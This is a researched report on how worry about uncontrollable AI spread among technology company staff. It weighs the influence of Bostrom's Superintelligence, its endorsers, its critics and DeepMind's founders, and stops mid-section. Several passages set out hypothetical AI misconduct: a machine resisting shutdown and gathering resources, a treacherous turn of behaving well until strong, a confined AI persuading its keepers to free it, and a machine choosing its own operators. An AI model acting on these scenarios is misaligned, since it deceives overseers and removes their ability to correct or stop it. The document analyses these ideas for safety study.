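# Interest in AI safety among technology company staff, and the influence of Superintelligence and other popular books

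## The ideas, the companies and the kinds of evidence

AI safety is work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field is broad. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 research papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that cause a system to make errors. This report covers a narrower and more disputed worry, that people may build AI systems so capable that nobody can control them. Until about 2014 this worry was mostly confined to a small circle of philosophers, futurists and online writers, but it has since spread to the companies that build AI.

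Five of those companies matter most. DeepMind, a London laboratory, has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Microsoft and Meta, which owns Facebook, were in other businesses before AI. One simple explanation of how the worry reached these companies is a single book, *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014 and which Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. Whether that explanation is right depends on who read the book, what they already thought, and what else was happening at the time.

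### The basic concepts

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Even the best chess program does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that outdid the leading specialists in chemistry, law, programming and persuasion would come much closer.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, explained how such a machine might arrive quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. For example, an AI system might find a way to build its successor in half the usual time, and the successor, being more able, might find the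 next saving sooner. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*).

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths, so the definition excludes a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which would be a horror but one from which humanity as a whole could recover. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, so people who accept this argument want safety work finished before the dangerous technology exists.

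The control problem, which researchers now usually call alignment, is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend. In an example from the same paper, Bostrom describes people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine does what its makers requested, but they failed to specify everything else they cared about.

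*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers two theses to explain why a highly intelligent machine might do something that seems stupid. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be extremely skilled at these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist, and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't estimate which ones companies are likely to build.

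The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most final goals give an agent reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and gather resources. A machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi has reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't compute while it is off, and reason to acquire more hardware. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and concedes that rival agents of similar power complicate the prediction.

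Both theses have critics, including the engineer Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes his 2019 argument that many uses of AI don't need an agent with goals, and that a collection of specialised services could supply the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the dangers. If he is right, the theses may be true of agents with goals, but nobody has to build such agents to get those benefits.

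### Where the ideas circulated before 2014

Little of this was new when *Superintelligence* appeared. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser posted on the forum LessWrong, starts with Samuel Butler in 1863 and includes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion by 1959. In 1970 he explained that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He also proposed an association to study the question. Muehlhauser concludes that these ideas developed gradually as they passed from person to person, rather than coming from a few great men.

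Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*), but none did. Meanwhile, AI research went through several slumps, and researchers retreated to narrow tasks such as vision and speech. Khatchadourian says this retreat left outsiders free to imagine what success might bring.

Many of the outsiders met on the Extropian mailing list, launched in 1991. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human life and ability far beyond present limits, and they were mostly enthusiastic about new technology. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Bostrom, Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, among the prominent members. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial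 Intelligence. The institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, says its original aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that giving such a machine humane values would be a serious problem, and the institute changed course. His blog posts later gave rise to LessWrong.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director, and at first it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI. According to Sandberg, an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the attendees, and Demis Hassabis of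 the newly founded DeepMind was one of the speakers. At least one future head of a leading AI company was therefore in contact with Bostrom's circle more than three years before the book was published.

### Attention, belief and action

People often say that a company "took AI risk seriously" without specifying whether they mean attention, belief or action. Attention means that staff have heard of the idea, belief means that they accept it, and action means that the company spends money or changes a decision. Staff can hear of the idea without accepting it, and they can accept it without the company acting on it.

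At a meeting in 2009, AI researchers paid attention to ideas that most of them did not believe. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Horvitz had known Good personally and thought the question was worth discussing. The researchers asked whether intelligence has an upper limit, whether a machine could skip the slow process of learning from experience, and whether software could rewrite itself without breaking. Most remained sceptical. Bart Selman, who helped to organise the panel on long-term questions, described the general view to Khatchadourian as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

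Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, worked at Google in 2015 and continued his research despite his concerns about AI. At a Royal Society meeting that year, he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. He also saw no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, then, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He did not expect AI to match people before 2070, which may have made his concerns less troubling to him.

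Musk acted by pledging ten million dollars in grants for AI safety research. The academics who applied for the money also acted, by doing safety research, but their applications are poor evidence of what they believed. The same caution applies inside companies. A firm may set up a safety team because customers or regulators ask for one, and a worried engineer may have no say over what the firm releases. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that many people do safety work without accepting any story about extinction, and may resent being assumed to accept one. The size of a safety team therefore measures a firm's action on safety but doesn't show how many of its staff believe such stories.

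### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they can tell us about why a person or company did something.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal emails and court exhibits | What people told one another at the time, before they knew the outcome | Conversations that nobody wrote down, and documents that neither side chose to file |
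| Sworn testimony given years afterwards | A participant's account of motives, tested by hostile questions | Whether memory is accurate, and how far the witness's stake in the case colours it |
| Published endorsements | The date by which a person knew an idea and would back it in public | Whether the person finished the book, changed their mind or did anything |
| Interviews | Reasons, sequence and detail that no document holds | Whether the speaker has tidied the story since |
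| Surveys | How common a view is among those who answered | What the others think, and where the view came from |
| Signatures | That a named person accepted one text on one day | How strongly, for what reason and at what cost |

The order depends on how close the evidence is to the event and what a person risks by distorting the truth. It would change if the question were how many staff hold a belief. Surveys would then come first, because a founder's emails don't show what the company's engineers believe.

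Even the best evidence needs to be read with care. Lawyers file the emails that help their client. A founder trying to recruit a worried researcher has a reason to sound worried too, so a private message can be as promotional as a press release. Still, the date of a message alone can show whether a concern came before or after a book was published.

Recollections recorded years later are weaker evidence than they look. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes how Martin came to fund Bostrom's institute. In the story that staff passed down, Bostrom captivated him at a university dinner. Bostrom says there was no single turning point and cannot recall which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013. Twenty years later, the institute's own people could not reconstruct its founding. Stories in which a book changes an executive's mind deserve the same suspicion, because they are just as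 easy to remember and repeat. Insiders also have reputations to protect. Sandberg, who worked at the institute almost from the start, credits *Superintelligence* with helping to spark a global conversation, but warns that his history "will not be unbiased".

### Why influence is hard to prove, and four explanations

Someone who picks up a long book on the dangers of AI is probably interested already. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the subject (quoted in Ough), so he had evidently seen other work on it. Showing that the book changed a reader's views would require a record of what the reader thought beforehand, and few people leave one.

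The other difficulty is timing. In January 2015, six years after the sceptical meeting at Asilomar, researchers met in Puerto Rico, and many prominent ones signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Bostrom's book had come out the year before, but so had a run of startling results from deep learning, in which neural networks learn patterns from very large amounts of data. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that machines would need at least another twenty years of research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Google had also bought DeepMind that year, and Musk's money was arriving. Khatchadourian suggests that the book may have drawn such a strong response because the field had advanced so fast. If so, the book drew attention to AI, but progress in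 AI also helped to sell the book.

The explanations to test against each case predict different evidence. If books caused the concern, people who had none before should have changed their views or plans soon after reading one, and its arguments should appear in their private messages. If personal contact and hiring caused it, there should be friendships, conferences and shared funders that came before the book, as with Horvitz and Good or Hassabis and the Oxford conference. Hiring can also produce a selection effect, since a company that recruits and keeps worried people will have a worried staff even if nobody there changed their mind.

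The cynical explanation for concern about AI safety is commercial interest. Talk of dangerous power can advertise a product, attract idealistic recruits and encourage rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. If this explanation is right, concern should be strongest where it is profitable and fade when it costs money, so decisions that left a company worse off are the best test.

The last candidate is the visible progress of AI. If this drives concern, concern should rise after striking results, even among people who have read nothing on the subject. MIRI had warned about superintelligence for two decades and had every reason to credit its own writings, yet in its official history it says that the success of ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023 than had existed before. But this describes public debate, and company staff had seen their models' abilities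 well before the public did.

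## Superintelligence and its endorsements, 2014 to 2015

*Superintelligence* is the book most likely to have brought worry about uncontrollable AI into technology companies. It was an unlikely success. Khatchadourian found some passages too speculative to take seriously, and Bostrom warned that many of his points were "probably wrong", adding in a note that he didn't know which.

### The argument of the book

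Near the start of the book, Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. Finding an owl's egg looks so difficult that they put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. In the rest of the book, he tries to show that people who build AI are in the sparrows' position.

Bostrom begins the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) with economic history. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, and he avoids the word "singularity" because of its utopian associations. He also admits that forecasters have a poor record. Since the 1940s, they have tended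 to predict that human-level AI was about twenty years away. He thinks this shows that the field's pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but leaves open how much difficulty remains.

In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage describes several possible routes to superintelligence. Scientists might copy a human brain into software, enhance people genetically, connect brains to computers, or link people and machines in better networks. Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route. Software has large advantages over brains because its owners can copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power.

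He then asks how fast the last stretch would go, and treats the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first human engineers supply the effort. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. A fast takeoff, in which a system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or less, therefore depends on improvement not becoming much harder along the way.

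Bostrom argues that slow progress in AI might give no warning until the final stage, using a comparison he takes from Yudkowsky. The brains of a village idiot and Einstein are almost identical, though people picture a wide gap between the two. Researchers might work for decades to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the least able human, and find that the step from there to genius is small. Bostrom doesn't exclude a slow takeoff, but he thinks people should take a fast or moderate one seriously.

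The speed of the transition to superintelligence matters because of competition. If the leading project is six months ahead, its rivals have time to copy its methods during a twenty-year transition, but a one-week transition would be over before they began. A fast transition could therefore give whoever controls the leading system what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their goals on the whole world. If nobody controls the system, the goals imposed would be its own. Since a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, Bostrom concludes that catastrophe is likely unless the designers take great care.

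Much of the remainder deals with precautions that look sensible and would probably fail:

- **Plain instructions.** A machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", as Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute put it. One told to make people smile might implant electrodes in their faces, an example that appears in The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*.
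- **Confinement.** Engineers could cut the machine off from the internet, but it might talk its keepers into releasing it, or work out a great deal about the world from its own code.
- **Testing.** A weak machine with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it means that a good record in the laboratory is poor evidence of safety.
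- **Restriction to answering questions.** Bostrom calls such a system an oracle. To find a hard answer it may still have to pursue goals and use resources, so it could contain the very kind of agent that its makers meant to avoid.

Bostrom prefers methods in which the machine works out what people value, because any list people wrote would leave something out. Brundage found none of the better proposals detailed enough to build soon.

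### What was new, and what critics disputed

Most of the ideas in *Superintelligence* predated the book. The intelligence explosion came from Good, the idea that different goals lead to similar behaviour from Omohundro, and the growth figures from Hanson. Even the orthogonality thesis, which Oxford later listed among the concepts the book developed, had appeared in Bostrom's 2012 paper. Khatchadourian says Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life. According to Brundage, interested readers before 2014 had to rely on conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalism such as James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

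*Superintelligence* was written by an Oxford professor and published by Oxford University Press, and this academic standing mattered because the subject had a bad reputation. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics avoided it for fear of being taken for cranks. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the same "reputational problem" and jokes that the centre's main contribution was to give a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?"

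Critics concentrated on the fast takeoff, and Brundage collects three of their objections. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them and found surprisingly little. If spending makes little difference, the extra effort from a self-improving machine might not speed up progress much either. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suggested that AI might run into a wall of complexity that human intelligence may also face. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

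None of these objections rules out a fast takeoff, but Bostrom hadn't shown that one is likely. Brundage thought the question unsettled but judged that the book had defeated what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. Defeating that view is much easier than showing that a fast takeoff is likely. Brundage was also a friendly reader who joined Bostrom's institute in 2016 and later worked at OpenAI.

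He was less impressed by the practical chapters. Bostrom recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but gives little help in telling them apart. He also wants rival AI projects to collaborate, but doesn't explain how to achieve this in a competitive market. An engineer persuaded by the book would have had no obvious task to start on. Researchers from Google and elsewhere tried to fill this gap in 2016 with the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

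### How the book reached company staff

The fullest account of the book's reach is *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford prepared for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of British universities' research that affects their funding. Oxford reports sales of over 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages by 2020. It also claims that *Superintelligence* reached more than seven million people. That figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk, about 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube, so it counts views of a short lecture and doesn't measure how many people read the book. The sales figure is more reliable, but it doesn't show how many buyers worked in AI.

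The book made the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014, before its official American release on 1 September. Bostrom then toured the United States. The Future of Humanity Institute's schedule (2014) lists him at Microsoft Research near Seattle on 9 September, Google's headquarters in Mountain View on 11 September and MIRI in Berkeley on 12 September. Google filmed its event for Authors@Google, a series in which writers present their books to employees. Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the video's notice, gives the video's publication date as 22 September and the host as Boris Debic.

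Oxford's case study lists a talk "at Google Deepmind" on that same date, 22 September 2014. The two are probably one event. Oxford's entry comes from a collection of websites and media, so whoever compiled it could easily have mistaken the upload date for the date of the talk, and Google for its London subsidiary. The tour schedule lists no DeepMind event. It includes an afternoon event in London on 23 September with no host named, but this may be the Royal Society of Arts lecture that 33rd Square (2014) covered that month. Bostrom may have spoken at DeepMind at another time that autumn, but Oxford's entry is weak evidence that he did.

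A talk at DeepMind, which had set out to build general AI, would have reached the people Bostrom's argument most concerned, but the Mountain View talk was open to a much more mixed audience. Google's series also hosts authors on all sorts of subjects, so the invitation doesn't show that managers shared his worry.

There is even less evidence of discussion among staff afterwards. Grace worked through the book in a series of posts on LessWrong from the autumn of 2014, which anyone at a company could have followed. Oxford had good reason to mention any reading group inside an AI company, but it names none. Some may still have existed, since informal groups leave few records.

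By the following spring, Bostrom was saying that firms at the front of AI research were heeding his warnings, according to a report in *MIT Technology Review* relayed by Siegel (2015) in *Oxford Prof. Nick Bostrom wants companies like Google and Facebook to help*. A columnist in The Irish Times' *Web Log* took the opposite view, joking that Google and Facebook seemed too busy teaching computers to play the board game Go to listen. Neither view is strong evidence, since Bostrom had an interest in being heard and the columnist was judging from outside the companies.

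### What Musk, Gates and Hawking said

Musk was the first, writing on Twitter on 3 August 2014 that Bostrom's book was "worth reading", that people needed to be "super careful with AI", and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both this message and a second from the same day, in which he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (East Idaho News, 2014) put the book's American release four weeks later, so Musk had probably seen a British or advance copy.

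Musk also recommended Barrat's book, and by October he was calling for governments to regulate AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. The tweet shows that he held the view by August 2014, but not that he got it from Bostrom.

Gates spoke on the subject at least three times in early 2015, and he recommended the book on the last occasion, in March. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January, someone asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and he replied that he was concerned. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Cosmos printed the exchange, in which Gates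 doesn't mention Bostrom. According to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015), Gates had said in an interview a week earlier that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

In March, at a talk in China, Gates recommended *Superintelligence* and said of those who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" The Future of Humanity Institute put the line "I highly recommend this book" at the top of its page for the book. Gates no longer ran Microsoft, and his recommendation didn't set its policy. He had stepped down as chief executive in 2000 and as chairman in February 2014, but he remained on the board and advised the new chief executive, Satya Nadella, on technology.

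Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI were not endorsements of the book, though accounts of its reception often mention him alongside Musk and Gates. Digital Trends pointed out in August 2014 that he had discussed the dangers of AI before Musk did. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* recalls that in late 2014 he suggested advanced AI could mean the end of the human race. Neither remark was about Bostrom's book. Khatchadourian writes that Hawking "echoed" its warning, which accurately describes the content of his remarks but doesn't establish whether he had read the book.

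Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research at Stanford, said that every intelligent person should read *Superintelligence*, an endorsement that carried more authority among engineers. Sam Altman also recommended the book on his blog in 2015.

### How AI researchers replied

Many people who built AI systems for a living were unmoved. The best-remembered remark came from Andrew Ng, who had taught at Stanford and built AI at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, for its article *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might be serious problems in hundreds of years but saw no productive way to work on either yet, and he was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

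Ng had technical reasons. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human learning must work very differently. He told Fortune (2015) that most of the recent successes came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to map an input to an output, and he called this a very narrow form of learning. He was still using the Mars comparison the following March, when Higginbotham (2016) quoted it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

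A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") noted that such disputes conflate several questions: whether a highly intelligent machine could have any goal at all, whether such machines are near, and whether they will turn evil as in films. Ng denied that the machines were near or would turn evil as in films, but Bostrom had claimed neither. Ng's remarks did not address Bostrom's point about goals.

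Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". When Khatchadourian pressed him, his disagreement with Bostrom was mainly about when AI would arrive. He accepted that the field would one day face deep philosophical questions, and thought most computer scientists would expect AI to arrive within a million years. But he said nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like it within five to ten years. AI has since advanced much faster than Etzioni or Ng expected.

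Two Microsoft researchers gave Khatchadourian different answers. Jaron Lanier said the debate was really about religion and that people were using an end-of-days story to cope with the human condition. That may describe some believers, but it gives no reason to think the argument is false. Horvitz recalled that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz was struck that outsiders now studied Good's paper like a Bible, but he still thought such scenarios were worth examining.

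The book also had defenders in the field. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that breakthroughs can come overnight. He liked to tell colleagues that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, after reading the remark in the papers. David McAllester, who had chaired the long-term panel at the Asilomar meeting in 2009, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain of being safe for fifty years. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists him among established researchers who took the danger seriously.

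Bostrom answered the critics in several places. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people form opinions on the subject too quickly, fit new ideas to familiar clichés and feel obliged to bring up science fiction. At the Royal Society, he told an objector that people tended to think the control problem was either hopeless or would solve itself easily, and that both views conveniently excused them from doing anything. On timing, he cited his own poll of AI researchers, in which the median answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. He called human-level AI "not a ridiculous prospect" for people already alive.

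The disagreement with Ng depends on how fast a takeoff would be and how long the control problem would take to solve. Overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly, and the colonists could deal with it when it came. If a takeoff is fast, nobody will have that chance with AI, and if the control problem takes decades to solve, even a distant danger is a reason to begin. But Ng had also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and the book contains little guidance on that. Safety research done before anyone knows what the dangerous systems look like may turn out to be useless.

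### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found, hosted the book's supporters and sceptics in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but by Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to one another.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of the participants, among them Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Google's participants included the machine learning researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Nancy Chang, a manager from its public policy team, and the person who ran executive communications for its research. A company might send policy and communications staff because it takes a danger seriously, or because it wants to know what others will say about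 it. Daniel Dewey, by then a fellow at Bostrom's institute, had worked at Google. Two of the students present later did safety research at AI companies, Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Viktoriya Krakovna at DeepMind. Both were committed to the subject before they arrived, as Krakovna had co-founded the host institute and Christiano already wrote about AI on his blog.

People from across the industry signed the open letter that came out of the meeting, including DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Horvitz of Microsoft and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Musk and Hawking signed as well. But the letter called only for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, so someone worried about faulty self-driving cars could support it as readily as someone worried about extinction. LeCun's views show that signing did not necessarily mean seeing the problem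 as urgent. In remarks summarised in the LessWrong discussion, he said that human-level AI was not near, and that people should talk about the issues without yet acting on them.

Musk then gave ten million dollars for research grants, and the Future of Life Institute ran the programme. Bostrom's institute helped assess the applications, and a new centre under his direction received 1.5 million dollars. Most of the money went to academics and non-profit groups, so it could affect company staff only indirectly.

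### Did the book change what companies did?

Oxford's case study contains the strongest claims. According to the university, the book and related research at Bostrom's institute led to new commercial policy on safety standards in AI, and work with staff at DeepMind and elsewhere contributed to those institutions' policies. British universities write these case studies to show that their research had effects, so they have no incentive to include failures.

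As evidence of the book's influence on the companies, Oxford cites two collaborations. The first is a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of Bostrom's institute on how to let people interrupt a learning system without teaching it to resist interruption. Orseau called it a pleasure to work with Armstrong and expected more joint work. The second is a 2020 report led by OpenAI, with contributions from the institute's researchers. OpenAI said it would adopt some of the report's recommendations. Neither collaboration shows that anyone at the companies had changed their mind because of the book. Concern at DeepMind certainly predated it. In a newsletter written before the book came out, MIRI reported that Legg took AI risks "quite seriously" and was far from the only person there who did.

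Oxford also quotes members of the public, one of whom wrote that the book made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. If many readers did so, the book could have changed who worked at the companies some years later, even if it persuaded no existing employees. Oxford counts dozens of people who said the book had changed their view of the risk, but doesn't trace what they did next.

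The best evidence of a changed mind comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 its chief executive published an account of three issues on which he had changed his mind. One was the risk from advanced AI, and he named *Superintelligence* among the things that had convinced him. The organisation committed about 115 million dollars to the subject between 2015 and the time of Oxford's study. This comes close to demonstrating influence, because there is an earlier view, a later one, a stated reason and a costly action.

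The book was one influence among several. GiveWell's review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, recommends *Superintelligence* to readers who want to get up to speed, and the blogger Tim Urban's informal posts to those who want something shorter. Its main source on recent progress in AI was conversation with AI researchers. Open Philanthropy's funding could pay for research and train people whom the companies later hired, a slower route to influence than an engineer reading Bostrom and raising the matter at work.

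A recommendation by Musk or Gates could have changed what engineers discussed only if the engineers regarded him as a good judge of AI. Ng contrasted the alarm with the experience of "those of us shipping AI technology", and colleagues who felt the same would have discounted a tweet from Musk, whose companies made cars and rockets. Some engineers would also have had to engage with the argument and not just the headline, or they would have ended up discussing killer robots. They would have needed to feel able to raise the subject without looking foolish. A famous name could help most with this, since it can make a topic respectable even among people who don't accept the conclusion. Finally, the conversation would have had to draw in staff who were not already interested.

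Dated messages from company mailing lists could test whether the endorsement or progress in AI raised interest among staff. A rise in discussion in August 2014, with links to the tweet or passages from the book, would suggest the endorsement did. A rise in November, when Google's software began to caption photographs, would suggest that progress in AI did. Attendance at the Google and Microsoft talks would be weaker evidence, because people who already cared about AI safety were the most likely to attend.

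The publicity may also have discouraged some discussion of AI safety. Khatchadourian found that the book had helped to create a polarised atmosphere, in which it was difficult for researchers to take a public position between predicting catastrophe and dismissing the risk. Engineers with moderate concerns had a new reason to keep quiet if they did not want to be associated with headlines about robots wiping out humanity.

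## DeepMind and its sale to Google

At DeepMind, concern about uncontrollable AI came before *Superintelligence*. Google bought the company in January 2014, about half a year before the book appeared, and by then the founders had bargained over who would control any general AI they built. One of them, Shane Legg, had written about the danger in 2008.

### What Legg thought before DeepMind existed

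Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power, but it helped Legg define intelligence precisely. He measured an agent's intelligence by how well it would achieve goals across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. The score doesn't depend on whether the goals are good. Legg concluded that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that "power amplifies intention".

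In the last chapter he asked whether such machines are possible. The human brain runs on about 25 watts, and its nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, while the wires on a microchip carry them about four million times faster. He therefore saw no reason to think the brain was the limit. He also roughly estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. The cortex has about 10¹⁴ connections, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 reached a tenth of that. Legg thought a powerful enough machine was only about ten years away, even if his estimate was a hundred times too low.

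Legg claimed only that nobody could rule out the possibility of building a superintelligence. But he thought ethical debate usually lagged behind technology, so people who waited until intelligent machines seemed close would have too little time to prepare. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem, and named Bostrom among the people who had warned of the danger. He also listed speakers at the institute's 2007 conference, including Google's Peter Norvig and the investor Peter Thiel. After finishing the thesis, he won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, according to a speaker's biography in Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*.

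Legg spoke about the subject to small audiences. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The last of his 43 slides set out what he called the Halloween Scenario for the early 2020s.

Legg's plan for dealing with the danger differed from the Singularity Institute's. In a blog post that year, he said the institute seemed to want one centrally coordinated project that would prove its design safe before building it. He thought relying on a single approach would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams while developing general ideas about safety, then concentrate on safety once a team made serious progress.

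The post helps explain why Legg, who was so worried about AI, helped start a company to build it. In 2011, DeepMind's first full year, he answered a written questionnaire in which he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that the chance of this happening soon after machines reached human level might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He saw this as a reason to learn how to build one, whereas Andrew Ng later gave a similar reason for leaving the problem alone.

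### Thiel's money

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, at University College London, where both worked on neuroscience. They founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their schooldays. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes how the three found their first large investor, Thiel, who funded an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. His talk in August 2010 was about using neuroscience to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a program that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person.

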